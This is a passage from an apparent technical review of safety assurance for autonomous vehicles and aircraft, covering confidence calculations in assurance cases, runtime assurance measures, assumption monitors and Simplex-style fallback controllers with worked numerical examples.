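The 2 is a conventional starting weight that matters less as evidence accumulates. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) applies the formulas to a traffic cone detector. The detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. If it had found 23 cones and missed one, the detection rate would have been almost the same, but the uncertainty would have been 0.077, over 90 times as high.

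The 0.0008 depends only on the number of cones in the test, not on whether they resemble the cones on real roads. Herd and Heinemann therefore add uncertainty for doubts about the dataset, but the formulas do not determine how much to add. Their work builds on a 2024 paper by Herd and Simon Burton, the co-author of *Safe AI*, and also updates the opinion during operation.

Subjective logic has separate rules for combining claims that must all be true and for combining several sources of evidence about one claim. If the sources are independent, their counts are added together. If two teams tested the detector on the same 2,440 cones and engineers treated their results as independent, the uncertainty would halve to 0.0004 without any new evidence.

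Herd and colleagues extend this to whole arguments. Engineers form a separate opinion of each link between claims, so they can believe the evidence but doubt that it supports the conclusion. They treat an assumption like the matching conditions in the 6.8% example, forming one opinion of the claim if the assumption holds and another if it does not, then weighing the two. They then mark the assumption as used. Without this step, engineers who were 90% confident that the road was dry might count the same doubt at two levels of the argument and end up with 81% confidence.

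### The probability of perfection

Testing alone would take about 3 million error-free samples to show a failure rate below one in a million, so engineers need other ways to support such claims. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) proposes one for a system with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is complex, and engineers claim only that it is reliable. Channel B is so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail in operation.

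Multiplying the two channels' failure rates would be unsafe, because a situation that is hard for one may be hard for the other. But if B is perfect, the system cannot fail. If B is imperfect, the worst case is that it fails every time A does. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect)

If A fails in one of every 1,000 situations and the chance that B is imperfect is also one in 1,000, the system fails at most once in a million situations. Engineers could support the figure for A with about 3,000 error-free tests. The figure for B is a judgement based on its design and analysis, and if it is ten times too low, the bound will be too. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to channels that are only "quasi-perfect".

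A neural network that recognises pedestrians is a poor candidate for channel B, because engineers usually know from testing that it makes mistakes. A simple radar check that brakes for any large object directly ahead is more suitable. However, the formula covers only failures to reach a safe state. If either channel can apply the brakes, either can also apply them for no reason, and an emergency braking system has to limit both missed and unnecessary braking.

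### Implausible results

Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 proposed techniques for calculating confidence in an assurance case. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. They changed a few inputs in the proposers' own examples while keeping the original rules and weights. Nine techniques gave implausible results. The other three could not be tested this way because they lacked a suitable example.

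In one example, a system had two identified hazards, and engineers had eliminated both. The safety argument also depended on whether the list of hazards was complete. With 85% confidence that it was, a Bayesian network gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway raised confidence in the list to 99.9%, confidence in safety rose to 90.0%. When they cut confidence in the list to 0.1%, meaning that it almost certainly left out hazards, confidence in safety was still 86.4%.

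Another technique was sensitive to how engineers group hazards. In an example with 21 hazards, the evidence showed that one was probably not under control, yet the calculated belief in safety was 0.765. When Graydon and Holloway relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, the belief fell to 0.079, although the system and the evidence about it had not changed. The first result is dangerous because good evidence about many hazards outweighed bad evidence about one, and a car that cannot detect cyclists is unsafe even if it handles 20 other hazards well.

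Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any of the techniques works in practice. One had been tested on 31 master's students, but the same experiment had been used to tune it. Another had been assessed in a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments. They conclude that there is no plausible justification for using these techniques to decide which critical systems to deploy.

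The altered examples may be extreme, and the methods may be accurate in ordinary cases, but showing this would take a study of ordinary cases. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different people reach similar figures for the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar figures, and whether systems with higher figures have fewer accidents.

### Matching the calculation to the argument

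Bloomfield and Rushby give the most detailed reply. They would calculate confidence only after reviewers had judged the argument logically sound. Reviewers could not accept a hazard list that was almost certainly incomplete, so they would reject the argument before anyone calculated confidence in it.

Their calculation also gives more sensible results when the list is in doubt. It multiplies confidence in the supporting claims by confidence in the "sideclaim", the condition that makes the step valid. In the hazard example, 90% confidence in the supporting claims and 85% in the list give 76.5%. Raising confidence in the list to 99.9% gives 89.9%, and lowering it to 0.1% gives 0.09%.

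Bloomfield and Rushby add that the right formula depends on why an argument has several supporting claims. The table applies some of their formulas to three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence. The braking examples are invented.

| Relation between the claims | Braking example | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and their dependence is unknown | Detecting, deciding and stopping, with possible shared causes of failure | 100% minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
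| All must be true, and they are independent | Detecting, deciding and stopping, with no shared causes | Product of the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers an equally important part of the problem | Braking by day, at dusk and at night | Average | 85% |
| All cover the same problem, and their evidence overlaps completely | Three analyses of the same tests | Highest confidence | 90% |
| All cover the same problem in independent ways | Camera, radar and laser | 100% minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

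The same three confidence levels can therefore give anything from 55% to 99.7%, so choosing the wrong formula could matter much more than a small error in the inputs. Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), when they applied an earlier version of the method to a safety case for an advanced AI model. One claim, that the developer would take a dangerous function offline within a week, depended on three steps held with 48%, 81% and 56% confidence. Adding the doubts gave 0% confidence in the claim, and multiplying the confidences gave about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby now argue that multiplying is right in this case, because each step depends on the ones before it and the estimates already allow for that.

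Their answer to regrouping hazards is less convincing. They take two hazards with 95% and 50% confidence, which average 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten hazards of 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. They call this example contrived, since arguments usually divide naturally and splitting a hazard would change the confidence in its parts. But their own weighted average is a better answer. If the first hazard accounts for half the risk, each of its ten parts should account for a twentieth, and the result stays at 72.5%. Engineers then have to justify the weights, and Graydon and Holloway complain that the proposals they reviewed gave no guidance on choosing them.

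The new method can also give implausible results. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90% confidence in the sideclaim that the two are independent, which gives about 89.6%. Adding the analysis therefore reduces confidence below the 95% from testing alone.

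This happens because multiplying assigns the claim zero confidence if the sideclaim is false. Even if the two sources were not independent, the testing would still support the claim with 95% confidence. Weighing both possibilities, as in the 6.8% example, gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. Multiplying makes sense for a hazard list, where an incomplete list undermines the whole conclusion, but it gives too low a figure here.

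Bloomfield and Rushby do not report the trials that Graydon and Holloway asked for. They see the numbers mainly as a way to compare arguments, find weak points and decide where more evidence is worth gathering. These uses require less accuracy than a decision to put a car on the road. A car that slows down when one of these numbers crosses a threshold also depends on that number being accurate, so Graydon and Holloway's criticism applies to run-time use as well.

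### Listing and removing reasons for doubt

Engineers can also build confidence without calculating a probability. In eliminative induction, they list reasons why a claim might be false, called defeaters, and try to rule out each one. For the claim that the brakes slow the car at 7 metres per second squared, the defeaters might be worn pads, a wet road and an overloaded car. Maintenance records could rule out worn pads and a rain sensor could rule out a wet road, leaving the load unresolved. Engineers can report this as two of three defeaters removed, a measure known as Baconian probability.

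The result is not a probability that the claim is true, and a single remaining doubt may matter more than all the others combined. The list of doubts is still useful because it identifies what to investigate next. For example, an engineer learns more from "two of three, with vehicle load unresolved" than from "67% confident".

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) introduced an approach that makes the search for defeaters central to the assurance case. Reviewers may even build a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is unsafe. The aim is an "indefeasible" argument, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes software that helps check such arguments, and repeats Bloomfield and Rushby's view that confidence cannot be reduced to one measurement.

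Some doubts about a safety argument always remain. Bloomfield and Rushby let engineers accept a doubt if its risk is negligible, or if the doubt is minor and there are few others like it. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable where 100 would not be. Engineers must also consider the worst that could happen if they have misjudged a doubt.

Like every other method, listing doubts misses conditions that nobody has thought of. A review team might never have listed the reflective strips from the IIHS tests as a defeater, since the strips are meant to make people easier to see. A team trying to prove the car unsafe may find more such cases than one trying to confirm that it is safe, but it cannot know how many it has missed.

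In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers must understand any critical component almost completely, and that this is infeasible for machine learning. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) applies this to driving by arguing that if a car uses learned perception to build its model of its surroundings, nobody can assure that the model is accurate. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby therefore urge engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI", so that a system's safety does not depend on its learned parts.

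On this view, no amount of testing could fully establish that perception detects every pedestrian from 40 metres away. Engineers could instead make a weaker claim, for example that perception misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000 under stated conditions. Assurance 2.0 allows probabilities inside claims, so they could argue for this one in the usual way and use the failure rate in the rest of the case. They would then need another part of the car, such as the radar check, to deal with the pedestrians that perception misses.

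## Computing assurance while the system operates

An assurance case for emergency braking might assume a clean lens and a dry road, and either assumption can fail within minutes. Confidence in the safety claims therefore needs to be recomputed as the car drives. Asaadi and colleagues express this confidence as an assurance measure, the probability, computed during operation, that a stated property of the whole system holds now or will hold shortly. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that taxies along a runway by itself.

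### Keeping an aircraft near the centreline

A camera on the aircraft's wing films the runway. From each image, a neural network with about 100 layers estimates the distance between the nose wheel and the centreline, and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's. A conventional controller uses both estimates to steer.

The claim is that the aircraft's true distance from the centreline stays below 2 metres, a limit based on advice from professional pilots. An accurate neural network does not guarantee this, because the aircraft can drift too far even when the network measures the drift correctly. If the network is wrong, the aircraft cannot directly observe the true distance.

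Asaadi and colleagues estimate the true distance with a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a Bayesian network repeated for successive moments, with arrows from each moment to the next. This assurance model divides the runway's width into nine strips, seven of which lie within 2 metres of the centreline. At each moment, it computes the probability that the aircraft is in each strip, using:

- the aircraft's probable position a moment earlier, and the estimates that the controller was then using to steer
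- the current image, which a set of 280 decision trees converts into a probability for each strip
- an out-of-distribution detector that checks the image.

If the detector flags the image, the model no longer treats it as a good guide to the aircraft's position. The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities of the seven middle strips:

P(distance < 2 m) = p₂ + p₃ + … + p₈

In one simulated run, it was about 95%.

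The model can also forecast by repeating the calculation without new observations. Asaadi and colleagues forecast six steps of 0.33 seconds, about two seconds in all, based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the side of the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit. The forecast should become less certain with each step, because it still depends on the last image.

### Deciding when the claim fails

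The claim fails when the model gives at least a 30% chance that the aircraft is 2 metres or more from the centreline. Asaadi and colleagues chose this threshold with their industrial partners, using engineering judgement to balance the risk of leaving the runway against that of stopping too often. Acting at 30% makes sense if missing a violation is about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm (0.7 / 0.3). That threshold may be reasonable here, since an aircraft 2 metres off the centreline is still on the runway, but it would be far too lax for a claim about hitting pedestrians.

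The threshold is also too high to flag unfamiliar conditions. Asaadi and colleagues designed the model to give every strip the same probability when the observations are unlike the data used to build it. The two outer strips then have a combined probability of 2/9, or 22%, which is below the threshold, so the claim would still count as holding when the model contained no information about where the aircraft was. A threshold of 20% would fix this but cause more false alarms.

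### Results in the flight simulator

Asaadi and colleagues tested the model in simulated conditions that were not in the training data for either the model or the neural network. In their results, "positive" means that the claim holds, so sensitivity is the share of moments within the limit that the system classifies correctly, and specificity is the share of violations that it detects. They count the original system as detecting a violation if the neural network's distance estimate is at least 2 metres.

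| Neural network trained in | Test conditions | Sensitivity: original | Sensitivity: assurance model | Specificity: original | Specificity: assurance model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 am | 0.85 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 am | 0.83 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 am | 0.87 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
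| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 am | 1 | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The largest difference was under an overcast midday sky, with a neural network trained only in clear weather. The original system recognised 1% of violations and the assurance model recognised 99%, but sensitivity fell from 1 to 0.8. If the aircraft were within the limit for 900 of 1,000 moments, the model would recognise 99 of the 100 violations, compared with one for the original system. It would also raise 180 false alarms, so an aircraft that stopped at every alarm would make little progress.

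The result for 11:45 am is more surprising, because the neural network had trained in clear weather at other times of the morning. It still recognised only a fifth of the violations, and the assurance model missed a fifth of them.

The comparison somewhat favours the assurance model. It was trained on about 37,000 images of its own, so part of its advantage may come from adding a second estimate for each image. It also raises an alarm at a 30% chance of a violation, while the original system does so only when it estimates a distance of at least 2 metres. Lowering that cut-off to, for example, 1.5 metres might have caught more violations. Asaadi and colleagues describe themselves as "cautiously optimistic", which seems fair for a test on simulated taxiing at constant speed. They also connected the measure to the aircraft's controls, where it helped determine whether the aircraft continued,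 slowed down or stopped.

### Updating the risk in a bow-tie diagram

The taxiing model covers a single claim, but a car faces many threats and has several defences. Safety engineers often show these in a bow-tie diagram, with threats on the left, a loss of control in the middle and its consequences on the right. The defences, called barriers, lie along the lines between them. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) recalculates the probabilities in such a diagram during operation.

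In their driving example, the threats are pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles in the car's path. The first barrier is a neural network that should slow the car in time. If it fails, the car approaches the obstacle too fast, and emergency braking is the second barrier. For each threat,

collision rate = threat rate × P(neural network fails) × P(emergency braking fails)

and the car adds up the results. The probabilities depend on the rain, on detectors for blurred or blocked cameras, and on a monitor for unfamiliar images. In the simulator, emergency braking succeeded about 83% of the time in the lightest rain and about 5% in the heaviest. Suppose the car meets one threat a minute and the neural network handles 40% of them. The collision rate is then about 0.10 per minute in the lightest rain and 0.57 in the heaviest.

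Hartsell and colleagues estimated each barrier's reliability from simulated runs, considering one condition at a time and then combining the results. This takes much less data than testing every combination, but it assumes that the conditions act independently. The method also assumes that the barriers do not share causes of failure and that the car has exact information about the weather.

Hartsell and colleagues' estimated collision rates followed the observed rates fairly well. In the easiest of six test scenes, they estimated 0.38 collisions per minute and observed 0.42. In the hardest, they estimated 1.96 and observed 1.67.

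Over 608 runs, the changing estimate also fitted the collisions better than a fixed rate, even though the fixed rate was calculated from the same runs. The paper reports a "likelihood ratio of 30.9", but this is the difference between two log-likelihoods, so the actual ratio is about 26 trillion. That ratio accumulates over all the runs, and the changing estimate made the outcome of a typical run only about 5% more probable.

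The simulated car averaged 0.83 collisions per minute, so these tests cannot show whether the estimates would be accurate for a car that rarely crashes. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that rare failures would need a different way of choosing test scenes.

The risk calculation takes only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs increased the time per decision from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. A car at 45 mph travels about 4 metres in the extra time.

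They also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle. When one of its thrusters lost power, the estimated chance of a collision rose to 25%, then fell to 15% after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters. They had not yet checked these figures against actual collisions.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

Engineers can sometimes prove that a neural network will control a vehicle safely, but the proof depends on assumptions about the vehicle and its sensors. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) proposes estimating during operation how likely those assumptions are to hold. The vehicle may still be safe if an assumption fails, so confidence in the assumptions should be a lower bound on the probability of safety.

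The example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. The proof assumes that the vehicle responds to commands roughly as its equations predict, which could be false in a strong current. It also assumes that the vehicle's distance estimates have limited errors, which could be false in murky water.

Some assumptions matter only at certain times. The assumption that the vehicle has not missed an obstacle matters when it has detected nothing, while the assumptions that a detection is real and its distance is accurate matter once it has detected something. Ruchkin and colleagues explain this correctly, but their formula swaps the assumptions about missed and false detections. A monitor built from the formula would ignore missed obstacles whenever the vehicle had detected nothing, which is when a missed obstacle is most dangerous. The error is easy to correct, but it shows that engineers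 have to check a monitor's logic as well as its probabilities.

The same researchers tested the idea in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021). Each assumption has its own monitor, and when a proof needs two assumptions, the simplest rule multiplies the two confidences:

combined confidence = M₁ × M₂

The product is too cautious if the same problem tends to break both assumptions.

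Ruchkin and colleagues also prove a limit on the average calibration error of the combined confidence when it serves as an estimate of safety:

error ≤ e₁ + e₂ + e₃

Here e₁ is the chance that the real system is safe when it behaves in a way the model does not cover, e₂ is the chance that the modelled system is safe when the assumptions fail, and e₃ is the calibration error of the combined monitor. If these are 5%, 10% and 10%, the stated confidence could be wrong by up to 25 percentage points on average.

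They tested the method on two simulated vehicles. One was an underpowered car that had to build up enough speed to climb a hill. The proof covered only the gentler of two slopes. The other was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, sometimes with a stuck fin. The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety.

| Monitor | ROC-AUC: car | ROC-AUC: underwater | Calibration error: car | Calibration error: underwater |
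|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 70% | 80% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Second assumption only | 67% | 66% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Product | 78% | 82% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Logistic regression on both | 76% | 83% | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian combination | 76% | 92% | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Combining the monitors improved the predictions, although for the underwater vehicle the product of their outputs was only slightly better than the first monitor alone. The last two methods need data from both monitors running together, whereas engineers can develop the monitors separately if they use the product.

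In the worst confidence range, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points for both vehicles. Squaring the product removed this overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but more than doubled the average calibration error. For the car, squaring barely changed the overconfidence. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors as "an early warning rather than a final arbiter of safety".

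### Combining hazards, conditions and model uncertainty

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) includes a system's operating conditions in the assurance calculation. Its example is a car that parks itself after the driver gets out. If the car and a pedestrian collide, the car must already be stationary.

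Their method has four steps:

1. Engineers list what the car must be able to do, such as detecting an obstacle, and the conditions that affect each ability.
2. They trace how a hazard could arise and lead to an injury. This identifies measurable conditions, such as visibility in fog or the car's speed.
3. They convert the resulting diagram of causes into a Bayesian network and add evidence about the training data, the tests and the detector's own uncertainty, which they measure with dropout.
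4. While driving, the car enters the current conditions and computes its confidence.

The same detector output could lead to lower confidence in heavy rain than in dry weather. This should help when the detector's own uncertainty does not rise in bad conditions, as long as the probabilities for those conditions are right. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and engineers can revise them using simulations.

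Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance built a working version in the CARLA simulator but report no figures for its accuracy or effect on safety. Some parts also look weak. For example, they measure how well the training data cover relevant scenarios by dividing the number of relevant examples by the total number of examples, so a dataset of 10,000 near-identical pictures of one relevant scene would get a perfect score.

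They also use simulations to refine the boundaries of the operational design domain. For a car travelling at more than 57 km/h in heavy rain, one set of learned rules oddly puts visibility above about 2.6 kilometres outside the domain and worse visibility inside it. An engineer would probably notice this, but only by reading the rules.

### When a hazard is missing from the model

A system can have high assurance for one claim while facing a danger that the claim does not cover. Asaadi and colleagues leave obstacles on the runway out of their claim, so their assurance measure could be close to 100% even if the aircraft were heading straight for a truck parked on the centreline.

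Hartsell and colleagues assume that engineers have identified every class of hazard, so a threat missing from the bow-tie diagram adds nothing to the estimated risk. If the diagram gives 0.1 collisions per minute and a missing threat causes another 0.3, the car's estimate is a quarter of the true rate. Updating the diagram's probabilities does not correct this error. The estimate would look as precise as one from a complete diagram, which supports the earlier criticism of confidence figures.

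The method of Ruchkin and colleagues does not need a complete list of hazards, because a monitor can detect that an assumption has failed without identifying the cause. For example, a strong current, a stuck fin and a tangled rope could all make an underwater vehicle turn differently than its equations predict. This helps when something unexpected happens, but only if the monitors are accurate and the failure affects an assumption that they check.

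Missed detections are especially hard to monitor. If a car's cameras miss a pedestrian, the car still steers and brakes as predicted, so a monitor that tracks its motion raises no alarm. Only another source of information, such as radar, could reveal the mistake.

*Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (Schleiss, Carella and Kurzidem, 2022) proposes using monitors because it is difficult to list every uncertainty in advance. The monitors detect when the system may be exposed to an unknown hazard. When a monitor raises an alarm, the system immediately takes a safe action, and engineers begin to redesign it so that it can handle the hazard in future.

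### Revising the safety case after a surprise

The second effect requires a dynamic assurance case, which engineers revise using evidence from operation. If an argument needs updating after the system enters service, updating it is better than leaving it unchanged, even if the argument was invalid to begin with. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) gives that invalidity as the reason why, on the traditional view, an assurance case should rarely change after approval.

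Software can recompute an assurance measure many times a minute, but Asaadi and colleagues say the assurance argument should change between missions, because it exists mainly to convince people. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) proposes connecting the assurance case to the software that operators use to monitor a vehicle remotely.

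Engineers also have to decide which evidence to collect. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) do this by asking what could challenge each claim in the safety argument during operation. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each attached to a claim. Some indicators, such as accident counts, show harm that has already happened, while others, such as the number of low-confidence detections, can give an earlier warning.

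Herd and Heinemann use an early-warning indicator for their traffic cone detector. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Every ten frames, their software updates the degree of belief that the detector performs well enough.

Simply adding the new results to the detector's 2,440 test results would make the belief respond very slowly. For example, seven successes and three violations would lower the success rate only from 95.7% to 95.6%. Herd and Heinemann therefore apply an extra penalty that moves weight from belief to disbelief as soon as violations occur. In their simulations, belief dropped quickly after a violation and recovered slowly.

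This makes sense for a warning signal, but the result is no longer the probability supported by the evidence, and they acknowledge that the rule is not Bayesian. The indicator also requires the cones' true positions. The simulator provides these, but a car on the road would need another sensor or a later review of its recordings.

### Gradual loss of safety margins

Surprises can also build up without an accident. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safety measures to improve performance. As long as nothing goes wrong, the system appears as safe as before. The paper compares this drift to driving with traffic that is speeding.

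They return to the taxiing aircraft with invented numbers. One safety measure disengages the neural network if it loses track of the centreline. It worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. Operators then let the aircraft drift further before disengaging the network, so that aircraft spend less time on the runway. Over the next ten taxi operations, the measure fails to meet its original requirement four times. Denney and Pai combine the results:

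(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 71%

They also raise their estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured from 5% to 6.7%. The estimated probability of leaving the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, an increase of about 49%. The risk stays in the same official category, so a check based only on categories would miss the change. When operators also delay emergency braking, the probability rises to 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the original figure, and exceeds the safety target even if no aircraft has left the runway.

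However, the calculation treats six of the ten operations inconsistently. It counts them as successes for the safety measure, but also as operations in which the markings were visible and the measure was not needed. If the aircraft needed the measure only four times and it failed every time, the measure's estimated reliability should be 24/36, or 67%, and the estimated risk would be higher. Field data can therefore mislead engineers if the data do not include how often a safety measure was needed.

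Denney and Pai do not yet cover changes to the structure of the bow-tie diagram, such as replacing a barrier. Their method can show that a known risk has grown, but people still have to add a new hazard to the diagram, work out its causes and choose a defence. After the crash in Tempe, for example, a revised safety case would have needed a claim about pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, evidence that the new software tracks them, and an indicator for objects whose labels keep changing.

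The new software needs its own evidence too. If engineers retrain the perception network, the old error counts no longer describe it, and a fix that helps the car detect jaywalkers could make it worse at detecting cyclists. Repeating every test delays the fix while other cars keep driving with the known fault. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on this problem in *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* and found that several questions about releasing such updates both quickly and safely remain open.

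## Switching to a safe controller in time

An alarm or a low assurance measure protects people only if a fallback controller takes over while the system can still avoid harm. The usual design for this is the Simplex architecture. Its main controller performs best but may contain neural networks that nobody can fully check. Its fallback controller is simpler, and engineers check it separately. A decision module passes on the main controller's commands while they are safe and otherwise switches to the fallback. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare the design to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and set of brakes.

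The main controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how an automatic system rescued an F-16 student pilot in May 2016. The pilot blacked out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected that a crash was imminent, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

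The decision module does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace a neural network controller without repeating the proof that the fallback is safe.

### The recoverable set

A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph has not crashed yet, but no controller can save it. The decision module therefore has to check whether the car is still in the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. For a car driving straight at an obstacle, with full braking as the fallback, the condition is

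d ≥ vτ + v² / (2b)

where d is the distance left, v the speed, b the braking and τ the delay between the danger arising and the brakes acting. At 15 m/s (about 34 mph) with braking at 5 m/s², stopping takes 225 / 10 = 22.5 metres. A delay of 0.5 seconds adds 7.5 metres, so an alarm with less than 30 metres left is too late. If the alarm comes at 25 metres, the car still hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

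At ten frames a second, a monitor that waits for five suspicious frames in a row uses up nearly all of a half-second margin before it raises the alarm.

Uncertainty about the car's state or the road also moves the switching point. If the distance estimate may be five metres too long, the car has to switch when the estimate is 35 metres. If the road may be wet enough to halve the braking force, the switching point moves from 30 to 52.5 metres.

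### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A safety filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible instead of handing control to a separate fallback. It chooses the command u closest to the main controller's command, among those that keep the system in the recoverable set:

minimise ‖u − u_main‖, subject to u being safe

One common way to define "safe" here uses the car's spare distance, h = d − v² / (2b), which is zero at the edge of the recoverable set if the delay is ignored. The filter lets h shrink only in proportion to what is left:

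dh/dt ≥ −γh

For the braking car, this condition requires braking of at least b(1 − γh/v). With γ set to 1 per second and the car at 15 m/s, the filter requires no braking with 37.5 metres left, 2.5 m/s² with 30 metres left and the full 5 m/s² with 22.5 metres left. If the main controller is already braking at 3 m/s² with 30 metres left, the filter does not change its command.

Passengers would probably prefer this to a sudden full stop. However, the filter relies on a model of how each command changes h, and an error in b or d affects the filter as much as it affects a switch.

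### Computing the switch with reachability analysis

The recoverable set of a car steering around moving obstacles has no simple formula, so engineers can use reachability analysis. This computes every state the car could reach within a fixed time, given the uncertainty about its current state and its dynamics.

Musau and colleagues did this for a one-tenth-scale racing car. Every 50 milliseconds, their software assumes that the main controller's latest command will stay the same for one second. It then computes a series of boxes that contain every position the car could reach in that time. If a box overlaps a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, the fallback controller takes over. The boxes are always somewhat too large, which causes false alarms, so the software recalculates them with finer time steps until it reaches its 25-millisecond time limit.

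One second of look-ahead was enough because the racing car drove at no more than 1.5 m/s and could stop within that second. The car in the braking example needs at least two seconds of look-ahead, since it covers 30 metres in that time.

Musau and colleagues tested three main controllers in simulated races, with five one-minute runs in each of 12 set-ups. The table shows the total number of runs that ended in a collision.

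| Main controller | Runs with a collision, without Simplex | With Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network steering from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Steers towards the largest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The paper states that collisions fell for the gap-following controller too, but its results show an increase. All ten collisions happened at 0.5 m/s, a speed at which this controller had none without Simplex. The fallback was a version of the same controller with a top speed of 0.3 m/s, and it may have got in the way of rivals driving at 0.5 m/s. Musau and colleagues had not formally verified the fallback, so their architecture as a whole has no safety guarantee. In later tests, a much longer look-ahead eliminated the collisions, but the fallback then drove much more of the time.

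They also measured how uncertainty affects the switch. They let quantities such as the motor's response vary within a range, and the boxes had to cover every value in it. In half of the tests, the software had the car's exact position. In the other half, it had a set of position estimates based on sensor readings, and it checked the command from each one. The table shows the share of time the camera-based network was allowed to drive.

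| Uncertainty about the car's dynamics | Exact position known | Position estimated from sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% |
| 10% | 80% | 73% |
| 20% | 63% | 58% |
| 30% | 45% | 42% |
| 40% | 37% | 18% |
| 45% | 38% | 1.6% |

Modest uncertainty had little effect, but at 45% the network hardly drove at all when the position was also uncertain. The total area of the boxes had grown about 240-fold. If engineers must always assume the worst road and the worst sensor readings, the fallback will do most of the driving. A run-time uncertainty estimate could let the car use the main controller much more often, because it would show when the uncertainty is small.

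### Keeping a safe plan ready before any alarm

A drone above a busy road has no safe place to land, so an alarm there helps only if the drone already has a fallback plan. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) therefore requires the system to have a workable fallback plan at every moment.

Their method uses model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Each time, it makes two plans:

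- a main plan that pursues the task using the learned perception
- a fallback plan that does not use the learned perception and ends in a recovery set, where the system can stay safe indefinitely.

For a drone, the recovery set might contain all the states in which it has landed in a field. The fallback plan has to work for every perception error within a stated limit, and both plans must start with the same action. The fallback plan is therefore still available after that action, and the controller follows the rest of it if an alarm comes at the next step.

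In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground where landing was unsafe. It kept a plan to land on the near side, then slowed down and crossed once it had found a plan to land on the far side. A drone that planned its fallback only after losing its vision came down in the unsafe strip.

The alarm must come no later than the first perception error that exceeds the limit, because the fallback plan starts from the last position estimate. Sinha and colleagues use conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold. They record the anomaly score at the first excessive error in each calibration run, then choose a threshold that would miss at most a fraction δ of such errors. Setting δ to 0.1% would require about 1,000 recorded perception failures.

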